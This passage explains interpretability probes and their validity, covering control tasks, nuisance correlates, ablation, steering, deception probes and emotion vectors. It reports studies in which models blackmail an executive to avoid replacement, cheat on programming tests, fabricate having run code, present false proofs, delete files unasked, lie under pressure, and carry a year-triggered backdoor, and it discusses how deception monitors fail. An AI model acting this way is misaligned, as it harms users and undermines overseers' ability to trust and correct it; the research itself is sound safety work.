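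Salaudeen and colleagues accept this argument. If olympiad scores reliably predict accuracy on textbook algebra, they think the scores can be used for that forecast without settling whether the olympiad measures reasoning or pattern recognition. They would also require more evidence when the possible harm is greater. A model that sorts emergency patients would need strict conditions and independent replication, while a model that plays puzzle games would face lighter requirements. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy their whole checklist, but they ask benchmark makers to explain any items they skipped.

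*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that anyone who draws a conclusion from a benchmark should state and examine the conditions under which it holds. For a forecast, this check need not take long. METR had four maintainers review a few hundred patches, which was enough to show that a widely used score overstated how much AI-written code projects would accept.

The objection is weaker in the case of developers who advertise a score as proof of reasoning, because they could avoid the extra work by claiming less. A developer without convergent and discriminant evidence can still report that a model solves 95% of a set of school mathematics problems.

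## What the accuracy of an interpretability probe shows

A benchmark scores what a model writes, while a probe scores the activations that the model computes before it writes. A probe's weights, like the items of the MMPI's depression scale, are chosen only because they separate two labelled groups. Even a probe that separates favorable reviews from unfavorable ones almost perfectly may be responding to something other than sentiment, so its accuracy does not show where the model represents sentiment.

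### How researchers train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to tell from a model's activations whether a restaurant review praises the service. The researcher labels a few thousand reviews, runs each one through the model without changing its weights, and saves the activations at one layer. Every token has its own list of activations, so the researcher averages the lists or keeps only the last token's. Each review then has one list $h$ of several thousand numbers and one label.

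The simplest probe is the average list for reviews that praise the service minus the average list for the others:

$$w=\mu_1-\mu_0$$

Another common method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights step by step until the scores fit the labels. Either way, the score is the weighted sum $w^\top h$. We can also think of $w$ as a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far a review's activations lie along it. Researchers usually train probes at several layers and report the AUROC on held-out reviews.

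A high AUROC supports the claim that a probe can decode the opinion of the service from these activations. People often make two stronger claims. One is that the probe's score tracks the opinion of the service rather than something that tends to accompany it, such as the opinion of the food. The other is that the model uses what the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that activations can contain information that is left over from earlier processing and that later layers never use.

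### Control tasks

A probe's high accuracy may be due more to the classifier than to the activations. If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough classifier with enough data can learn almost any labels from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They also gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those. The random labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which label.

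A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real labels correctly and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with an extra layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two accuracies its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The extra layer raised accuracy on the real labels by 0.1 points and made the probe much better at memorizing random ones.

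Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second, where their selectivity was 31.4. The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may therefore come from making individual words easier to recognize, rather than from representing grammar better.

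*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Random labels are easier to memorize when the activations clearly identify each word, so part of that success may come from the activations. Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review, *Probing Classifiers*, also covers two problems that random labels do not address: a probe can rely on something that merely correlates with the property, and the model may not use the property at all.

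Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes to test one particular alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it solve a task when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states help more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was on average 0.28 higher for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes were detecting more than position.

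### Two perfect scores

A probe can pass a control task and still measure the wrong thing. Klein proves this with two imaginary scores. Let $T$ be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let $N$ be 1 if it praises the food and 0 if it doesn't. The scores are

$$s_1=T\qquad\qquad s_2=T+\alpha N,\quad 0<\alpha<1$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the four kinds of review score as follows:

| Service | Food | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
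|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.5 |

Under $s_2$, every review that praises the service scores at least 1, and every other review scores at most $\alpha$, which is less than 1. Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ therefore rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, so both have an AUROC of 1. Changing only a review's opinion of the food leaves $s_1$ the same but moves $s_2$ by $\alpha$. In this example, $\alpha$ is half the average gap in $s_2$ between reviews that praise the service and reviews that don't, provided that opinions of food and service are unrelated. A larger test set would not reveal the difference, because AUROC depends only on how the scores order reviews with different service labels.

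### Changing only the nuisance

To find out how often this happens in practice, Klein trained probes on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in four settings. Each setting had 70 ordinary probes, ten at each of seven layers. In the main experiment, the target and the nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts. For example, 90% of the reviews that praised the service also praised the food.

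The test used texts edited to change only the nuisance. For the restaurant reviews, these edits came from an existing dataset and were written by people. For the other texts, a language model swapped pronouns and first names or rephrased a few words. Two AI judges compared each edited text with its original, and the analysis used only the edits that both accepted. The share accepted ranged from 41% for the restaurant reviews to 93% for the biographies. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how much a score moves when the wording changes but neither attribute does.

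The table gives the average shift in score as a share of the gap between the two target classes. A shift of 1 would mean that changing the nuisance moved the score as far as changing the target class. Each range covers probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Shift in Qwen | Shift in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
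| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Words such as "not" | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Words such as "I" and "my" | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Placebo edits typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. In the worst case, rewriting what a review said about the food moved its "service" score 83% of the way from one service class to the other. The AUROC did not distinguish that probe from one with a shift of 0.54.

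Checking that a probe responds to its target would not have exposed the problem, because all of the most accurate restaurant probes shifted by about the full gap (0.84 to 1.19) when the edits changed the opinion of the service. Such a check provides convergent evidence but not discriminant evidence, which would require testing whether the probe also responds to things other than its target.

Choosing the most accurate probe would not have reliably helped either. The rank correlation between a probe's AUROC and its sensitivity to the nuisance ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings and models. The more accurate Gemma probes tended to be less sensitive to food in restaurant reviews but more sensitive to gender in biographies.

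### Training data and the choice of probe

Most of the systematic shift came from the training data. When the target and the nuisance agreed in only half of the training texts, so that they were uncorrelated, the average shift in the biographies and Amazon reviews fell to within 0.08 of zero. In the restaurant reviews, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen. But shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. For a typical restaurant probe, food edits still moved individual scores up or down by 0.25, while the average shift was 0.07.

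The two Amazon settings show that a probe can depend on a nuisance with no natural connection to the target. Words such as "not" appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, whereas words such as "I" are about equally common in both. When Klein made the two kinds of word equally predictive of a negative opinion in training, the probes depended at least as much on "I" as on "not". A developer could create such a dependence by accident, for example by collecting complaints from customers' emails and praise from advertisements, which seldom use the first person.

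Developers can't always get balanced training data, but they may be able to choose a better probe. One method is to label the nuisance in a development set and pick the probe that does best on texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews of restaurants with good food and bad service. In the three settings where the usual choice, the most accurate probe, was clearly sensitive to the nuisance, this method reduced the shift by 0.02 to 0.15 and lowered AUROC by an average of no more than 0.012. Adding probes trained after removing the nuisance's direction from the activations reduced the shift further. For the Qwen restaurant probes, the shift was 0.69 when the probe was chosen by accuracy, 0.54 when it was chosen by the disagreement cases, and 0.34 when the new probes were also candidates. With the new probes included, the average drop in AUROC was at most 0.007 in each of the four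 settings.

These criteria do not guarantee a valid score, because a score that simply reversed the opinion of the food would rank every disagreement case correctly. The loss in AUROC can also be larger. In an additional experiment on toxic comments, where the nuisance was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people, the same selection lowered AUROC by about 0.035. But it dealt with a serious fault in the probes with the highest AUROC, which usually ranked harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

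The study has other limits. It examines one named nuisance at a time, so a probe that does not respond to the food could still respond to prices or review length. The two AI judges agreed only poorly to moderately. When two further models reread a sample of the accepted "not" edits, one judged that 12% had changed the meaning or broken the text, and the other 22%. The 90% agreement is close to the natural rate in the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons were men and 91% of the nurses were women, but for the first-person words it is an artificial stress test. The results cover only linear probes on two fairly small models. Klein concludes that passing such tests is necessary for the claim that a direction measures a concept, but not sufficient.

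### Whether probes isolate known concepts

Someone has to think of the nuisance before running these tests. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found a way to detect reliance on correlates without naming them. They trained probes to recognize 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, from the activations of an image classifier. For each object, they collected 50 pictures that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing it. They then trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from other pictures without the object.

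The second probes were trained without any examples of the object, yet they identified the objects in new pictures with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The car probe responded to roads and vegetation. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Some of this similarity follows from the procedure, since the first probe was used to select the pictures on which the second was trained. The 74% accuracy is harder to dismiss, because it shows how accurate a probe can be without training examples of the object.

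Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used artificial sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often two of these attributes occurred together, such as positive sentiment and science. Probes identified their own concept consistently until the correlation in the training data passed about 0.5, and then got worse. This fits Klein's results reasonably well. Agreement in 90% of texts corresponds to a correlation of 0.8, and agreement in 70% to a correlation of 0.4. At 70%, the most accurate probes shifted by no more than 0.14 in the biographies and Amazon reviews, although the restaurant probes still shifted by up to 0.54.

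The wording of the training prompts can matter as much as the texts. Several research groups have used probes to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and have compared the scores of larger and smaller models. The probe's direction is the average activation on prompts that announce a test minus the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, with the same task text inside each. Two directions built with the same pair of prompts but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built with different pairs.

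Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, larger models appeared better at recognizing tests with 21 of the 36 pairs and worse with the other 15. The correlations with size ran from −0.99 to +0.94. Four models are very few, but each pair gave much the same trend on different halves of the test items, so chance in the choice of items does not explain the disagreement. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Noël estimates that the comparison's reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be only 0.02 with unlimited test items but 0.54 with unlimited prompt wordings. As with the children's word test and their classmates' judgments, the method affected the results more than the trait did.

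### Removing a direction

A probe can also correctly detect information in the activations that the model does not use. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without one artifact, the view through a microscope lens, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. They then added the artifact to the test pictures. The more often it coincided with melanoma in those pictures, the more importance a linear probe assigned to it. Its share of the total importance across 18 artifacts and diagnoses reached 12%, although the classifier had not changed.

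To find out whether a model uses something, researchers have to intervene. One method is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and let the model continue:

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If the activations are 3 and 1 and the weights are 1 and −1, then $w^\top h$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ are both 2. Subtracting $w$ once leaves activations of 2 and 2, whose weighted sum is 0. Removing each input's component along $w$ in this way gives every input the same probe score, so the probe can no longer distinguish them. Yanai Elazar and colleagues developed this into a test called amnesic probing in 2021. If the model's behavior changes after the removal, something in the removed direction contributed to that behavior.

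A probe's accuracy is only a rough guide to the effect of removing the direction it identifies. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports removing a direction associated with capitulation, in which a model abandons its answer, from each of three models. The probes scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Removal had no effect in the first two models and reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points in the third. Even the weakest probe was significantly better than chance. These results are compatible with an accuracy threshold below which removal has no effect, but three models are too few to locate it.

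In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a single probe for whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how much they mattered to the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

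The researchers chose the shared features for their apparent influence on the answer, which partly explains the difference between the first two groups. The difference was also smaller on statements not used in the ranking, at 12% against 8.5%. The low overlap between the rankings is better evidence that a probe's weights do not show which features the model uses.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced which features of a small Gemma model raised a toxicity probe's score and which determined the model's next word. Removing the features that only the probe depended on lowered its average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. Removing the features that only the next word depended on changed that word every time and left the score at 102. But the next word is a narrow measure of what the model uses. A model reading a harassment report that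 quotes an insult may not use the insult's toxicity to choose the next word, but may still use it a paragraph later.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a negative result is generally hard to interpret. The model may store the same information in several places, so that removing one copy has no visible effect. The removal may also be incomplete. Or it may damage other concepts that share the direction, and then a change in behavior would not be evidence about the intended concept.

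### Steering

Steering adds something to the activations instead of removing it:

$$\tilde h=h+a\,v$$

Here $v$ is a direction and $a$ sets how hard to push along it. If pushing along a "positive sentiment" direction makes a model write more cheerfully, the direction has some influence on its writing. Researchers often use a probe's weights as $v$, but the best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing it.

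Suppose, for example, that one activation is the concept plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. Steering along the probe's direction would therefore change both activations, though the concept affects only the first. The difference between the class averages, by contrast, points along the first activation alone.

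Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions that runs from a probe with a strong correction for noise to the plain difference of averages:

$$w_\lambda\ \propto\ (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_W$ describes how the activations vary among texts of the same class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for this variation, and a very large one leaves just the difference of averages. For a fair comparison, they steered along each direction until the model's predictions on neutral sentences had changed by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model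 and concept. They calculated all their probes with this formula, so the result may not apply exactly to probes trained in other ways.

This makes some failures of steering hard to interpret. *Representation Without Control* (2026) concerns the realization effect, in which people's willingness to take risks depends on whether a loss is final or only on paper. A probe could decode the relevant condition from a Gemma model's activations, but steering did not control the model's choices. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between decoding and control for Qwen3 14B, although two Llama models did relatively well on both. Either the models make little use of the information or the researchers steered in the wrong direction. Testing several directions would help to tell these explanations apart.

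### What to call a direction that changes behavior

Successful steering shows that a direction influences a model's output, but doesn't establish what the direction represents. Suppose a direction combines opinions of a restaurant's service and its food. Steering along it makes the model write that the waiters were charming. A researcher who looks only at comments about waiters will call it the service direction, though a direction for general satisfaction would pass the same test. To name the direction correctly, the researcher also needs to know what else steering changes.

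Mueller and colleagues measured this for features from sparse autoencoders. Most features were sensitive to only one of the four attributes by the usual correlational measures, but steering the feature most closely associated with a concept often changed other concepts too. The ratio of the effect on the intended concept to the total effect on unrelated ones averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. A ratio below 1 means that the side effects together exceeded the intended effect, though each may have been smaller. The researchers measured these effects with further probes at the model's last layer, so the results depend on how well those probes isolate the concepts.

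The way a model's answers change when features are removed can also show that a label for those features is wrong. Tiwari and colleagues had instructed their model to answer deceptively. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, and the model did not become more accurate. The features seem to have supported the answer "True", whether or not it was correct, but someone who knew only that removing them changed the model's answers might have called them deception features.

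In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward "unknown" on factual questions. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers had varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had kept repeating the same wrong answer. This result would be expected if the direction represented uncertainty, but also if steering were a general push toward saying "I don't know", which would overturn weakly held answers first. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether steering also makes the models less confident on multiple-choice questions that don't allow them to decline.

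### When decoding is enough

A probe can work as an alarm even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, and even if the probe's direction is mislabeled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a model that researchers had trained to behave normally when the prompt indicated the year 2023 and harmfully when it indicated 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from the model's activations on simple pairs of text, in which it answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe detected the harmful mode with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training texts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. The researchers attributed this to the two modes producing such different activations that many directions would have separated them. The probe is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents danger,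 even though it was a very good alarm for this model.

A probe used as an alarm does need to be tested on the kind of traffic it will monitor. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that grade language learners' proficiency from their writing. On collections of texts like those used in training, the probes beat a simple baseline by 0.141 on a scale of agreement with human grades. On other collections the advantage was only 0.043, probably because the probes had partly learned to recognize languages and topics. Google's probes for detecting cyberattacks had a similar problem with long prompts.

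A service alarm that also responds to food can be adequate if food and service go together in the traffic as they did in training. But its mistakes will be concentrated among the exceptions, and an overall accuracy figure can hide whom they affect. With the fault described above, a toxicity alarm's mistakes would mostly affect people who write harmlessly about Muslims or LGBTQ people. A developer can check this by labelling enough real comments of that kind and counting the false alarms, without needing a theory of the direction.

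The check also has to reflect how rare the bad cases are, which AUROC does not account for. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and an alarm catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of other requests. Among 100,000 requests, it will catch 95 of the 100 attacks and raise 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than 5% of its alarms will be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a second check that takes more time or compute, but not if it makes the system refuse the request.

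Checking the alarm also takes a lot of labeling because attacks are rare. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about one. The developer can label every flagged request to learn how many are attacks, but has to search a much larger sample of unflagged requests to estimate how many attacks the alarm misses. The developer will need to repeat both counts after updating the model, since the probe's old weights may no longer fit the model's activations.

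## Lie-detection probes and emotion vectors as cases of disputed meaning

Researchers usually name a probe after the labels they trained it on. They call a probe that separates true statements from false ones a "truth probe", and a direction computed from stories about desperate characters the "desperate" vector. Readings from both predict some of what language models do, but researchers dispute both names. A developer can ignore the dispute if someone has already checked the reading against the outcome the developer wants to predict. If no one has, the name is often the main reason to expect the reading to predict that outcome.

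A high score from a lie-detection probe could mean at least four things. The statement may be false, or the model may represent it as false. The model may be lying, which means asserting something it represents as false. It may also be deceiving someone, which it can do with true statements. When a model lies because researchers told it to, all four usually occur together, so a probe that fits the labels could be detecting any of them.

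### Finding truth without labels

People cannot label statements that they are unable to judge. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a question. The researchers wrote out each question twice, once with each answer, and recorded the activations for both versions. They subtracted the average activations for each answer, so that the probe could not simply detect the word "yes", and then trained the probe to minimize

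$$L=(p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}-1)^2+\min(p_{\text{yes}},\,p_{\text{no}})^2$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are its scores for the two versions. The first term penalizes scores that do not add up to 1, and the second penalizes indecision. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly, which suggested that the probe was reading something closer to knowledge than to output.

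Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that this loss cannot distinguish truth from other features. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it ends in the word "banana", a probe has zero loss if it gives the "yes" version 1 and the "no" version 0 when the feature is present, and does the reverse when it is absent. Many probes therefore reach zero loss, and training tends to find whichever feature stands out most in the activations. When the researchers added "banana" or "shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews, the probes often sorted the prompts by the added word instead of by sentiment. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to predict what Alice thought. The second result matters more in practice because opinions are much more common in ordinary text than randomly added words.

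Training a probe on labeled statements does not remove the problem. In 2023, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both the method of Burns and colleagues and supervised probes. The supervised probes trained on plain factual statements did poorly on negated statements of the same kind.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They found one direction in the activations that follows truth in general and another that reverses when a sentence is negated. To see how this could mislead a probe, suppose that a model has only two relevant activations, with these invented values:

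| Statement | First activation | Second activation | Score of a probe trained on plain statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| False, plain | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| True, negated | 1 | −2 | −6 |
| False, negated | −1 | 2 | 6 |

The probe's weights are 2 and 4, the average activations for true plain statements minus those for false ones. It classifies every plain statement correctly but misclassifies every negated one. If the training data include both kinds equally, the weights become 2 and 0, and the probe gets all four right. A probe that Bürger and colleagues trained on both kinds was about 94% accurate. The failures on negation were therefore compatible with models representing truth, but the original training data did not distinguish truth from a second attribute correlated with it.

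### When a representation counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein later set out four conditions for treating an internal representation as something like a belief. Accuracy requires the representation to mostly match the facts on subjects the model should know about. Coherence fails if, for example, a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.7 to "Paris is not in France", because those scores cannot both be degrees of belief. Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, so that researchers do not need separate probes for geography and medicine. Use requires the representation to help determine what the model does.

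A signal can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The features that Tiwari and colleagues removed from a model met the condition of use. But they seemed to support the answer "True" whether or not it was correct, so they probably did not encode what the model took to be true.

Goodfire describes its hallucination scores as the model's "belief", and to support that description, the scores would also have to meet these conditions. Similar detectors did poorly on the errors Cheang and colleagues studied, which were based on strong associations. That counts against the scores meeting the accuracy and uniformity conditions. Checking coherence would take a separate test with negated and reworded claims.

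People hold contradictory beliefs too, so under a strict version of these conditions no one would have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this result by treating the conditions as matters of degree, but this leaves open how much coherence is enough. The answer probably depends on the purpose, as Larroulet Philippi argued for validity in general. An alarm for false statements only needs to be accurate on the text it will monitor. Claiming that a model lied also requires evidence that the model represented the statement as false.

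### Testing deception probes on new lies

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B. One training set paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest. The researchers then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading in a simulation and deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The AUROC for distinguishing deceptive responses from honest ones ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

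This is strong evidence that something learned from simple instructions carries over to new scenarios, but the researchers judged that the probes were not yet a robust defense. The 1% rate came from chats that had nothing to do with deception, so it does not measure how often the probe would flag an honest answer about fraud or a novelist's request for a scene with a con artist.

Broader tests gave worse results. Later in 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in whether they concern the world or the model itself. The researchers tested three detection methods, which consistently missed certain kinds of lie. The methods had particular trouble when a reader could not tell from the conversation alone that the model was lying,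 which is when an internal reading would be most valuable.

In 2026 Vikram Natarajan and colleagues found that the performance of deception probes depended mainly on the pair of instructions used to train them, and recommended building separate probes for particular kinds of deception. Noël found that probes for whether a model recognizes a test are similarly sensitive to wording. If a small change in the instructions produces a substantially different "deception" direction, the word covers a family of different measurements, and we can infer little from it about which lies any one of them will catch.

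A more basic difficulty is deciding which responses are lies. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that researchers lack the clear examples they need to evaluate a deception detector. Labelling a response as deceptive requires judging what the model believes and intends. A model that says false things because a prompt assigned it a role may not be deceiving anyone.

One partial solution is to ask the model for its view. The honesty test MASK checks whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure from a user or a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other recent Claude models. When prompts called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked, while its written reasoning acknowledged that the claim was false. In such cases, the model's stated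 belief and its written reasoning both provide evidence of its view without relying on a probe. But the prompts called for these lies, so a detector that catches them may not catch lies that a model tells without being asked.

Anthropic has also used a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activations at one token and describes them in words. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported that a new strategy for a computer game had won "in my runs", although the model could not run code. The description of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which anyone can confirm from the session. Anthropic concludes that the model was aware of the fabrication. Another possibility is that the activations contained the information that no program had run, but the model did not use it to assess its own sentence.

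Agreement between different methods would help settle such questions, but so far there is little of it. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic compared two ways of detecting that a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. One was a probe built from paired prompts, and the other was a tool that describes activations in words. The probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with judgments based on the descriptions, though the two clearly agreed on some conversations. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this is weak convergent evidence, and it leaves open which method, if either, actually detects unspoken recognition of a test.

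### Emotion vectors from stories

The dispute about emotions concerns a larger set of directions. In April 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and asked the model to write short stories in which characters experience each one. They then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and computed a direction for each emotion. Anthropic calls these directions emotion vectors and does not claim that the model feels anything.

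Each vector was most active on passages that clearly involved the corresponding emotion. The researchers also tried prompts that were identical except for one number. In one, a user says they have taken a certain dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose toward a lethal level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. This is useful discriminant evidence, because the activation of a vector that responded only to emotional words would not change with the number of milligrams.

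The researchers then tested for blackmail by giving the model a fictional company's emails, which show that another AI system is about to replace the model and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate and steering with "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering with "angry" also raised it, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage.

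The second experiment used programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failure, peaked as the model considered a trick that would pass the tests, and subsided once the trick worked. Steering toward "calm" reduced this kind of cheating. Steering away from "calm" increased it and produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Steering toward "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical.

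These results show much more than decoding, because the same vectors, computed from stories, changed behavior in office emails and in programming in the direction their names suggest. For both behaviors, the "calm" and "desperate" vectors had opposite effects, which a general disturbance of the activations would not explain.

### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests a different explanation of the same results. The model may represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People describe situations in emotional language, so stories about desperate characters are also stories about characters who are running out of options. If this is right, a vector computed from these stories captures only the part of the situation that emotional words describe.

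Linear algebra makes the claim more precise. Let $d$ be the direction that actually drives a behavior, and let $P_E d$ be its projection onto the space spanned by the emotion vectors, which is the part that some combination of them can reproduce. The share of $d$ that emotion vectors can detect is

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\lVert P_E\,d\rVert^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

If the emotion vectors cover only the first of two activations and $d$ has components 0.6 and 0.8, the coverage is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Steering along the first activation still pushes the model partly along $d$, so it may change the behavior. But a situation that changes only the second activation will not change any of the emotion readings.

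*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare emotion vectors with a sentiment direction. Coverage needs a baseline because a large set of vectors will cover part of any direction by chance. In a model with 8,000 activations per layer, 171 random vectors would cover about 2% of an arbitrary direction.

Peiris takes most of the evidence from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. In it, researchers studied destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked to delete. They cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step and let the model continue. Steering with the "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering with vectors for frustration and paranoia, or for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", had the opposite effect. Transcripts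 without steering showed the same pattern of activity before destructive steps.

Anthropic found the effect of positive emotions "somewhat unexpected" and suggested that they push the model to act, while negative ones make it stop and think. Peiris points out that paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same effect. This is easy to explain if each moves the model into a situation that calls for care. However, an emotion and a trait can also have the same effect by leading to more deliberation, as happens in people, so this result does not rule out emotions.

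Some of Peiris's other arguments are weaker. In one episode, Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved. The "desperate" vector rose with each failure and fell when the model settled for a trivial special case. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as the model presented an incorrect final proof. Peiris finds this hard to explain as emotion, because the model had achieved nothing. But a person who mistakenly thinks a proof is finished will also feel satisfied, because emotions depend on what people believe they achieved.

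Peiris also argues that if desperation drove the cheating, the model's writing should have sounded desperate. People can be desperate and composed at once, so this argument is not decisive either. Peiris then writes that desperation steering changed the tone of the output but not the behavior. The reported result is nearly the opposite, because cheating increased while the tone sometimes stayed calm.

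*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), a study of models attempting hacking challenges, gives better evidence that the names can mislead. It reports that steering with "calm" raised the score by 2.1 percentage points over ten repetitions and steering with "desperate" raised it by 2.0, although the two vectors point in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.41). "Patient", which is close to "calm" (0.86), added only 0.4 points. One would not have predicted these results from the vectors' names or from the similarities between them. The effects are small, though, and the estimated gain from "calm" had shrunk from 6.4 points in the first trial.

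The emotional explanation led to a correct guess about blackmail and cheating from the meaning of ordinary words, an advantage that Peiris does not fully answer. The situational explanation has no fixed list of situations, so it can fit almost any result by describing the situation afterward. Peiris makes the same complaint about emotions, which can fit any result if each behavior has its own emotion. Cronbach and Meehl's remedy for both is to write down the predictions first and check them against new data.

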